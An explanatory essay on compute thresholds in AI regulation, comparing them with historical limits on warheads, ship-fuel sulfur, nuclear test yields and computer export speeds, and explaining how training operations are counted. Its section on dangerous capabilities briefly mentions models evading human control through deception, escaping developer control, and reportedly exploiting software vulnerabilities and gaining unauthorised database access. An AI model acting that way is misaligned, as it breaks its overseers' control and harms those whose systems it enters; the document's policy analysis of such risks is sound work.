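# Training-compute limits and the changing relation between compute and dangerous AI capability

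## What compute limits count and what they are meant to prevent

Several laws and treaty proposals identify powerful AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Defenders point out that this number is clearly defined and hard to fake. Critics reply that the danger depends on what a model can do, and that no fixed number of operations matches a given level of capability for long.

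The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called weights, that determine how an input such as a question becomes an output such as an answer. Developers train a model by running large amounts of text and other data through it while a program gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Most of this process consists of multiplying and adding numbers on specialised chips. Computers hold these numbers in floating-point format, a machine version of scientific notation, so a single arithmetic step is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a legal duty, a review or a ban applies. California's threshold, for example, is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

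### Counts, speeds and the stages of a model's life

A count of operations differs from the speed of a chip, which is the number of operations it performs each second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens the count to the distance a car has travelled. Speed is then what the speedometer shows, and speed multiplied by time gives the count. The H100, a common AI chip from the company NVIDIA, has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Sixteen of them running flat out would get through 10^22 operations in roughly a week, 10^24 in two years and 10^26 in two centuries. A hundred thousand of them would need about twelve days for 10^26. (Real training runs fall short of the rated speed, so the true times are longer.)

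A limit on operations per second restricts a cluster of chips, whereas a limit on total operations restricts a training run, however long it takes. Proposals use both. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) mentions figures of 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a training run. The abbreviations are easy to confuse, even for specialists. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the unit of the training thresholds as operations per second, which would make them limits on hardware rather than models.

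Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns general patterns from a large, broad body of data. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on selected examples, or sets it tasks and reinforces the behaviour that succeeds, which is called reinforcement learning. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question. One answer takes very few operations compared with a training run, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can in time use far more compute for inference than its developer used for training. The legal thresholds count compute used for training and exclude compute used to answer users' requests, though lawmakers have not settled on one rule for which parts of training to include.

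Counting only training compute limits what a threshold can do. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) treat restricting training, post-training and inference as separate capacities that a government might need. They argue that once someone has trained a dangerous system, rules on training matter less and governments would have to regulate how people run it.

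### Why governments count operations at all

People use training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities because they think it tracks them and is easier to measure. A recital of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

Legislators worry about dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities of a model that could cause severe harm. The 2023 US executive order on AI listed three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful offensive cyber operations, and evading human control through deception. California's law, which covers similar dangers, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50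 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with one of the same kinds of weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Some of this was speculative when the legislature passed the law in 2025, but GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) cites models that had found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and had gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

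The EU's concept of "systemic risk" is broader. The definition that accompanies *Article 55* of the AI Act covers harm to people's health, security or basic rights, or to society at large, if the harm stems from a model's high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale.

Instead of limiting compute, a rule could limit dangerous capabilities directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, say they would prefer this, but they give the standard objection that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. A developer can estimate the number of training operations in advance. This is a strong argument for compute limits if a government wants to step in before a dangerous model exists, but a weaker one if it is content to act between training and release,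 when the model can be tested.

### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025, but its approach continued in state legislation.

The EU set its main line ten times lower. In the European Commission's current text of *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 operations carries a presumption of "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. Such capabilities, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains, are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. (A lower line, at 10^23, helps the Commission's AI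 Office decide whether a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose in the first place.)

The developer can contest the presumption. Under *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The notice may include arguments that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The developer of a classified model must also evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

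California reused the figure from the revoked federal order. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, regardless of what the model can do. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, must publish a basic transparency report when releasing it and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must send the state summaries of the risks from their own internal use of frontier models. The revenue threshold measures a company's ability to handle the paperwork, not how dangerous its model is. Both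 thresholds were still in place when National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) examined the law in July 2026.

New York and Illinois followed California's general plan. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS traces the high training-compute thresholds common in such American bills to Biden's order, and notes that legislators often add a test of revenue or compute spending. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, shortens the reporting time for incidents to 72 hours. Its main duties use the same $500 million revenue line as California's, and the New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, also requires large developers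 to submit to independent audits, a requirement that California and New York considered and dropped. Those audits begin in 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

### Filter, trigger and cap

A compute threshold can serve as a filter, a trigger or a cap, depending on what happens when a model crosses it. A filter selects models for closer examination, and what happens next depends on the results. A trigger attaches fixed duties to every model above the line, regardless of what an examination would find. A cap forbids training beyond the line. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends only the milder uses, and describes a threshold as a reason for further scrutiny rather than an end in itself. SB 53 uses its threshold as a trigger. The EU's rule is partly a filter, because a developer can argue that its model should be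 exempt and the Commission can include models below the line. It is also partly a trigger, because the four duties apply to every model that remains covered.

A badly set threshold does limited damage when it is used as a filter or a trigger. If it is too low, some companies test or report on harmless models. Setting it too high is more serious because a dangerous model can miss its initial examination, but a regulator with the Commission's power to designate models can still apply the rules to it.

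Caps have a shorter history and exist only as proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains an early draft. The most detailed proposal is an agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's staff expect that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Scher and colleagues intend the agreement for the United States and China first and other states later. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and require advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to the post-training of existing models, because many of these took more than 10^24 operations to train and their weights are already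 public.

These figures are far below those in force. A training run of 5 × 10^25 operations would create no duty under SB 53 and a rebuttable presumption of systemic risk in the EU, but it would be fifty times the legal maximum under the MIRI draft. Under the draft, states are also to assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation aims to build superintelligence. Unlike in the EU, a developer cannot rebut this presumption by pointing to the model's characteristics. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists permitted responses ranging from sanctions to targeted cyber or military action as a last resort.

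Setting the cap too low or too high could do serious harm. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train, so a cap of 10^24 would forbid training similar models. MIRI's staff acknowledge that this would prevent some useful systems from being built, though the draft lets its technical body make exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. They believe a cap that is too high would permit an irreversible catastrophe. In a post on how they chose the figures, they write that nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence, or to reach any other notable dangerous capability. They call 10^24 a gamble that this much compute, with the methods and data available when the agreement begins, will not be enough. They argue for a low figure by analogy with a driver in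 fog, who should brake if he knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is. This is a reasonable argument for caution if one accepts that the danger exists, but it does not favor 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25, and the drafters describe their numbers as guesses.

### A stable count and a stable danger

Arguments for compute thresholds often conflate two claims. The first is that the count is stable, meaning that two people who apply the same rules to the same training run get the same total, and an operation in 2030 is the same as one in 2026. The second is that the relation between the count and the danger is stable, meaning that a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2030 can do about as much harm as one trained with 10^25 in 2026. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, as when developers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

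The list of advantages in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* shows how easily claims about measuring compute blend with claims about danger. According to the article, training compute is objective and quantifiable, developers can estimate it before training, and others can verify it afterwards. These advantages concern measurement. The link to danger depends on another listed advantage, that compute corresponds to a model's performance, which the article qualifies by noting that better algorithms could greatly reduce the compute an advanced model needs. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who support a cap, likewise expect innovation to make any fixed threshold out of date before long.

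MIRI's staff cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and they suspect the true rate is faster. Suppose the estimate is right and some dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, which is California's threshold. Even if every operation were counted correctly, the capability would take 10^25 operations in a little over two years and 10^24, the MIRI cap, in a little over four.

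Whether such a shift defeats a threshold depends on what the threshold is meant to catch. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the 10^25 threshold is meant "to capture the most advanced models". That target is relative, so as long as developers keep enlarging their biggest training runs, the threshold has to rise to pick out only the leading models. MIRI wants to keep every model below an absolute level of ability, which requires lowering the threshold as methods improve. California's legislators included both concerns in the findings of SB 53. They wanted to track the frontier while sparing smaller companies behind it, but they also found that those companies' models may in future pose catastrophic risks, for which the state might need another law.

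## Why limits on warheads and sulfur held and limits on computer speed did not

Governments have written numerical limits into treaties and export rules for decades, so we can see how such limits have held up over time. Four cases are closely relevant to compute limits: nuclear warheads, the sulfur in ships' fuel, the size of underground nuclear tests, and the speed of exported computers. They differ in what officials measured, who could check the measurement, and how closely it tracked the harm officials were worried about.

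### Warheads

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning nuclear warheads on long-range missiles and bombers ready for use. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) says each country could also have no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and no more than 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the limit of 800 was meant to stop either country from keeping spare launchers that it could use to quickly expand its deployed force.

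The negotiators of the *New START Treaty* chose a unit that inspectors could see. Under Article III, the number of warheads on a missile is the number of re-entry vehicles mounted on it. A re-entry vehicle is the casing that protects a single warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. Inspectors visiting a base could therefore choose a missile and count its re-entry vehicles. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the earlier START I treaty instead associated each missile and bomber with a certain number of warheads, without counting re-entry vehicles.

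Neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers in peacetime, so counting the weapons on board would have given a total of zero. The negotiators agreed instead to count each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20 weapons. Fifty bombers therefore added 50 to a country's total but could deliver 800 or more weapons. The official totals understated both arsenals, but each side knew roughly by how much, and bombers were counted the same way from the treaty's first year to its last.

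A limit on warheads limits the danger almost directly, because one warhead can destroy a city, but a warhead's effect also depends on its yield (the energy of its explosion) and its accuracy. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows only with the cube root of the yield. Against a hardened target such as a missile silo, halving the distance by which a warhead misses therefore helps as much as making the explosion eight times larger. A country could make its 1,550 warheads more threatening to its rival's missiles by improving their accuracy, without breaching the limit. These gains are limited, because landing closer adds nothing once a warhead is accurate enough to destroy its target.

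Both countries made significant reductions over the treaty's 15 years, and the Federation of American Scientists attributes them to the limits together with each side's modernisation plans. However, The Republic, an Indiana newspaper, reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. The two governments had already extended the treaty by five years, and it lapsed in February 2026.

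Putin had offered to keep to the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. President Trump first said this sounded like a good idea, according to NTI, a nuclear-security organisation. But in January 2026 he told the *New York Times* that if the treaty expired, it expired, and that he would make a better agreement. He wanted the new agreement to include China, according to the German broadcaster DW. China had never accepted limits on its strategic weapons, and its stockpile had nearly tripled since 2020, to just over 600 warheads, according to a Pentagon estimate cited by NTI.

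The warhead limit ended because the treaty had an expiry date, relations broke down between the two governments that had to renew it, and a third arsenal grew outside it. The unit of counting had little to do with this, since a re-entry vehicle was as easy to count in 2026 as in 2010. The consequences could come quickly. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, warned senators that if the United States began to add deployed warheads, Russia could pull ahead by loading more onto the missiles it already has.

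### Sulfur in ships' fuel

Heavy fuel oil contains sulfur, so ships that burn it emit sulfur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain. Annex VI of MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, limits sulfur as a percentage of the fuel's mass. The worldwide limit began at 4.5%, fell to 3.5% in 2012 and has been 0.5% since 2020. In emission control areas, which are mostly busy coastal waters, the limit has been 0.1% since 2015. The Mediterranean became such an area in 2025, and REMPEC, a regional centre for dealing with marine pollution, has published guidance on writing the stricter limit into national law.

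Chemistry fixes how much sulfur dioxide forms when sulfur in fuel burns, so the amount does not change over time or with engine design. Nearly all the sulfur leaves the engine as sulfur dioxide, and the rest as other sulfur compounds. A sulfur atom has a mass of about 32 units and joins with two oxygen atoms of about 16 units each, so the sulfur dioxide weighs twice as much as the sulfur. A tonne of fuel at 3.5% sulfur contains 35 kg of sulfur and yields about 70 kg of sulfur dioxide. At 0.5% it yields about 10 kg, and at 0.1% about 2 kg.

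The sulfur limit is less tightly linked to total emissions and harm. It does not limit how much fuel ships burn, so total emissions can rise with trade. Ten kilograms of sulfur dioxide also does more harm off a crowded coast than in mid-ocean, which is why the limit is lower near land. But neither causes the kind of drift that worries critics of compute limits, because no new technique can get 70 kg of sulfur dioxide out of a tonne of 0.5% fuel.

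Several people can check a fuel's sulfur content, and most of them have no stake in the ship. *Amendments to MARPOL Annex VI*, from the IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, defines sulfur content as a percentage of mass measured by an approved test standard. It also defines three kinds of fuel sample, taken at delivery, from the fuel in use, and from the fuel the ship is carrying. The supplier must state the sulfur content on a delivery note and sign a declaration that the fuel meets the limit, according to the Australian maritime regulator AMSA. IMO's *Fuel oil availability and quality* advises the crew to monitor both the note and the sample. Inspectors in port can then check the documents, test the fuel with portable kits in some countries, and send samples ashore if the result is doubtful, according to *Sulphur 2020 PSC inspections*, a guide from the shipping insurer UK P&I Club.

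Shipowners may also comply without using low-sulfur fuel. AOG Digital's *Bunker Delivery Note Amendments Enter into Force* explains that a ship can burn fuel above the limit if the state where it is registered accepts an equivalent method, such as a scrubber that washes the exhaust. To match the emissions of fuel with 0.5% sulfur, a scrubber on a ship burning fuel with 3.5% sulfur has to remove about 86% of the sulfur dioxide. Regulators can allow this because instruments can measure the gas in the exhaust, so an owner can show that the harm is low even when the fuel's sulfur content, the proxy for that harm, is high. AI developers who contest the EU's presumption of systemic risk make a similar argument, but they have no instrument comparable to a gas analyser to prove it.

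### The size of nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. That is the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to individual explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation, which might otherwise have been used to hide weapon tests.

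The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was a political choice. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. His secretary of state raised the proposal to 150 after learning overnight that the secretary of defense would accept nothing lower. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 was most likely chosen because it disrupted the American weapons programme least. The limit took effect only in 1976, and the United States used the time before then to test warheads and bombs with yields around two to seven times the limit.

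Nobody outside the test site can count kilotons as an inspector counts re-entry vehicles. The two governments intended to estimate each other's yields from seismic waves, which involves two steps. Analysts first take the strength of the waves at many stations around the world and average it into a magnitude. They then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula of this form, in which A and B are constants derived from explosions of known size:

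magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

Magnitude varies with the logarithm of yield, so a small error in magnitude produces a large error in the estimated yield. With typical constants, an error of 0.1 in magnitude shifts the estimated yield by about a third.

The constants also depend on the site. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give versions that other seismologists had worked out for the two main test sites, with the yield Y in kilotons:

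- near Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan, magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log Y
- in Nevada, magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log Y

For a test of exactly 150 kilotons, the Kazakhstan formula gives a magnitude of 6.08 and the Nevada formula gives 5.68. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a magnitude of 6.08 from Kazakhstan would estimate about 470 kilotons and conclude that a legal test had been more than three times the limit.

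The difference comes from the upper mantle, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress. The mantle under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic waves' energy, while the mantle under Kazakhstan is cool and lets them through. American officials had reason to know that the site mattered, because they had set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965 and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

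When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration protested in private. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed to be corrected for geology. But it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it wanted to be sure not to underestimate Soviet tests. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the US government's repeated accusations of "likely" Soviet violations from 1981 to 1990.

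Experts and commentators disagreed publicly about whether the accusation was fair. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and had thereby made tests of around 300 kilotons legal. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argued that neglect of geology had led to false charges of cheating.

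The evidence is on the side of Evernden and Marsh. Measurements of heat flow, electrical conductivity and several kinds of seismic wave all indicated hot rock under Nevada. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still came out above 150 kilotons, but van der Vink and Paine report that all of them fell within the scatter one would expect if every test had been legal. (Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so the two works are not independent of each other. The study drew on many other researchers' measurements, though, and several government panels had recommended a larger correction.)

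Officials also misread the remaining uncertainty. Seismologists said their estimates were accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 might actually be 300. But the chance of a 300-kiloton test being measured at 150 or less was under one in 40. A government planning to cheat could not know whether the estimate would be too high or too low, and a 200-kiloton test might as easily have been measured at 250.

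Calibration corrects yield estimates that are consistently too high or too low. If the host country sets off an explosion whose yield both sides know, seismologists can work out the right constants for estimating yields at that site. The 1974 treaty required the two countries to exchange such data once they ratified it. The United States did not seek ratification, so they did not exchange the data until 1988.

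That year each country also measured an explosion at the other's test site, in the Joint Verification Experiment. The American team favoured a method called CORRTEX, which uses a cable hung in a second hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. An error of one metre in the distance between cable and bomb can change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. At the Nevada test CORRTEX gave between 155 and 163 kilotons, which would have put the United States in breach. The State Department insisted that the test was legal, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with leading to ratification in December 1990.

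The threshold itself survived all this. Both governments said they were complying, and between 1976 and 1990 they carried out some 500 underground explosions. It helped that the treaty tolerated one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. The limit may also have lasted partly because it restricted them so little. During those years missiles became more accurate and designers became better at predicting large yields from small tests, so neither side needed big explosions as much as before, and both went on developing new warheads.

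### Computer speed

From 1991 to 2006 the United States and its allies used a single score to decide which computers needed an export licence. They wanted to keep powerful machines from countries that might use them to develop weapons. The score, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), came from a formula that combined the speeds of a machine's processors, so the rule limited speed rather than a total.

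The strictest workable controls applied to about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. Selling a computer above the following levels to any of these countries required a licence. The levels come from three official accounts: *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), which is testimony by a congressional auditor; the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002); and *Export Controls* (2002) by GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress.

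| Change announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

In six years the level for military buyers rose 95-fold. GAO counted seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold.

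Computers below the new thresholds were still useful for weapons. Johnson gave examples from studies sponsored by the Commerce and Defense Departments. Engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on machines of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. Work on infrared tracking for warships took 8,000 to 9,000 MTOPS, and a simulation for submarine design took 21,000. One of the studies had concluded in 1995 that work at 20,000 MTOPS and above was very important to national security and that the government should strictly control its spread. The threshold for civilian buyers passed that level five years later.

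The government raised the limits because it could no longer enforce the old ones. Johnson noted that President Clinton, in his 1999 report to Congress, admitted that computers in the newly freed range had significant military uses, including aircraft design and anti-submarine sensors. They would have needed controls if they had not been widely available. In its 2002 report, the Commerce Department said the general principle was to set the limit just above what risky buyers could already get elsewhere. A limit set this way depends on what the market offers rather than on a judgment about how much computing power is dangerous.

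Officials did not always measure the market carefully either. The increase in the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 was based on a forecast that ten companies would be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors early that year. Defense officials told GAO that the forecast had come from the industry. When GAO contacted the ten companies in May, only one was making such a server. The executive branch had also not analysed all the military uses of the newly decontrolled machines, although the law required it to.

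A more basic problem was that engineers had learned to link many ordinary computers to work on one task, and no country needed an export licence to build such a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when a single machine needed a licence above 28,000. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure for deciding which machines to control. Some of them may have overstated how much clusters could do. Staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said that clusters were harder to run than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis found that they did not match a stand-alone high-performance computer.

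The formula also stopped ranking machines correctly. It counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap chips had begun to do very quickly for video and sound but which was of little use in scientific work. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, reported in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that this overstated the scientific ability of ordinary computers by as much as a factor of two. The formula also undervalued vector supercomputers, which process long lists of numbers at once and had greater military value. The Bureau's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), the successor to its 1991 guide to MTOPS, acknowledges that calculating MTOPS sometimes required manufacturers' private data, and that experts with the data still had trouble agreeing on the result.

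In April 2006 the United States switched to a new measure, adjusted peak performance, which an international export-control group had approved the previous December. It counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions per second, and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, roughly the share of its rated speed that each kind reached in practice. The threshold for requiring an export licence became 0.75 on this measure.

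The treatment of clusters shows how much now depended on the definition. A typical processor in the Bureau's examples scores 0.00156. If a Cray supercomputer joins 1,024 of them through its own specialised network, their scores add up to about 1.6, more than twice the limit. If a buyer puts the same number of processors into 256 ordinary servers and links them with standard cables, only one server counts, and the score is 0.006. The two systems have the same rated arithmetic speed and scores that differ by a factor of 256. There was a case for this, since a specialised network makes many hard problems easier and the government could still control who bought one. The price was that the score no longer reflected how much arithmetic a buyer could do. (A limit on the total operations in a training run avoids this gap, because the operations add up however many machines share them.)

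The revisions continued under the new measure. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* quotes a rule showing that the same governments agreed to raise the limit in December 2009. The older limit for embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, however, had hardly changed. In 2002 it was still 6 MTOPS, about the performance of an Intel 386, a chip from 1985, and almost any computer on sale exceeded it.

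Cheaper hardware also makes a fixed compute threshold for AI harder to enforce and encourages regulators to raise it. But better training methods reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, so each time regulators raised the threshold to keep up with the market, as the export officials did, it would move further from that amount.

### What made a number durable

A durable numerical limit needs a definition that stays clear as technology changes. MTOPS had an exact formula from the start, and by the Bureau's account it worked for more than ten years. Then chips appeared that its designers had not planned for. The definition of sulfur content has been easier to maintain because fuel oil is still the same kind of substance. Computing hardware and training methods change much faster than fuel, so precise wording in an AI statute is weak evidence that the definition will hold up.

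Someone other than the party under the limit must also be able to observe the count. The testing dispute suggests that the observation can be rough if both sides understand the errors. Random errors of a factor of two did not make the treaty unworkable, but a one-sided error of disputed size led to a decade of accusations against a country that was probably complying. It is a separate question whether outsiders can observe an AI training run even this well.

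A limit can survive in law even if the quantity it counts is not closely related to the harm, but it then does less to reduce the danger. The limits on nuclear tests lasted although the danger did not rise sharply at 150 kilotons. Of the four cases, only sulfur has a law of nature linking the quantity counted to the immediate damage, so defenders of compute limits should be cautious about citing its success. The relation between training compute and harm depends on the skill of the people who use the compute, which makes it more like computer speed.

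If the relation between compute and capability changes, someone has to be able to revise the threshold. That power was not enough to preserve the MTOPS limits, which the president could revise easily and did revise seven times. Revision worked for sulfur because each new limit had a predictable effect on emissions, so governments could decide how much pollution to allow and calculate the fuel limit from that. Export officials had no comparable target because, as Johnson complained, the government had never specified which military uses it needed to prevent. For AI, the equivalent would be a statement of which capabilities a threshold has to catch and an estimate of how many operations they currently take. Without both, the power to revise the threshold mostly leads to disputes between industry and security agencies.

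Meeting these conditions is not enough if the parties lose interest, as New START shows. The four cases are also not a fair sample, because people who defend compute limits tend to cite treaty limits that lasted. Those examples cannot show that a clear count made the limits last, since limits with equally clear counts may have failed and been forgotten. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, set exact limits on warship tonnage but ended in 1936 after Japan withdrew. Other proposals never became treaties because negotiators could not find anything to count, and these are even easier to overlook.

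The same objection applies to critics who cite only MTOPS. These cases can show how a numerical limit fails, for instance when products on the market surpass it or when two sides use different constants, but not how often limits fail. Measuring that would require a list of all the numerical limits that governments have adopted, including the forgotten ones, and a test of whether each one worked that did not depend on how long it stayed in force.

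## How the operations in a training run are counted

Developers estimate the number of operations in a training run, either from the size of the model and the amount of data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, noted that there was no standard method and that regulators might find the ambiguity a problem. The European Commission has since set out the EU's approach in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), while California's law has only a short definition.

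### Counting from the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the program multiplies each of the model's parameters, also called weights, by an input value and adds the product to a running sum. This forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition.

During training, the program then compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the model's layers to find out how to adjust the parameters. This backward pass needs two calculations in each layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that the program can adjust them. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the program can continue to the layer before. Each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about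 four operations per parameter. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the total C is:

C ≈ (2 + 4) × N × D = 6ND

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This matches the training compute budget in Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It is almost four times the EU's main threshold and a little over a third of California's.

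The formula 6ND leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the earlier ones in the text. Attention takes more work in longer texts. The fraction it adds to 6ND is roughly the text's length in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4% for texts of 8,000 tokens and about 67% for texts of 131,000. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a technical study for the Commission, gives the share of the model's training that used the long texts as only about 5%. The study's detailed count was 4.06 × 10^25 operations, about 7% above the 6ND figure.

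The European Commission suggests the formula for large "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Its test of whether a model is large enough seems to contain a mistake, because it compares one-twelfth of the text's length with the model's number of parameters instead of its width. A toy model with a million parameters, trained on texts of 131,000 tokens, would easily pass this test even though attention would make up nearly all its arithmetic.

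### Counting from the chips

The second method needs no details of the model:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models.

Meta reported about 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, the format Meta used. Meta's utilisation was about 40%, which gives:

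(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25

That is 16% more than the first estimate. With a utilisation of 35%, the two would agree.

Utilisation is the least certain number in this formula, and it is often not an independent measurement. Engineers usually calculate it by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations per token, which they get from a formula such as 6N, and then dividing by the peak speed. A chip-based estimate that uses this figure relies on the same assumptions as the model-based one, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates.

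Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. In earlier work they cite, the difference never exceeded a factor of two. They wanted developers to report both estimates and take a mean (the geometric mean in the main text, the harmonic mean in the annex). The European Commission accepts either method, provided the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9.0 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

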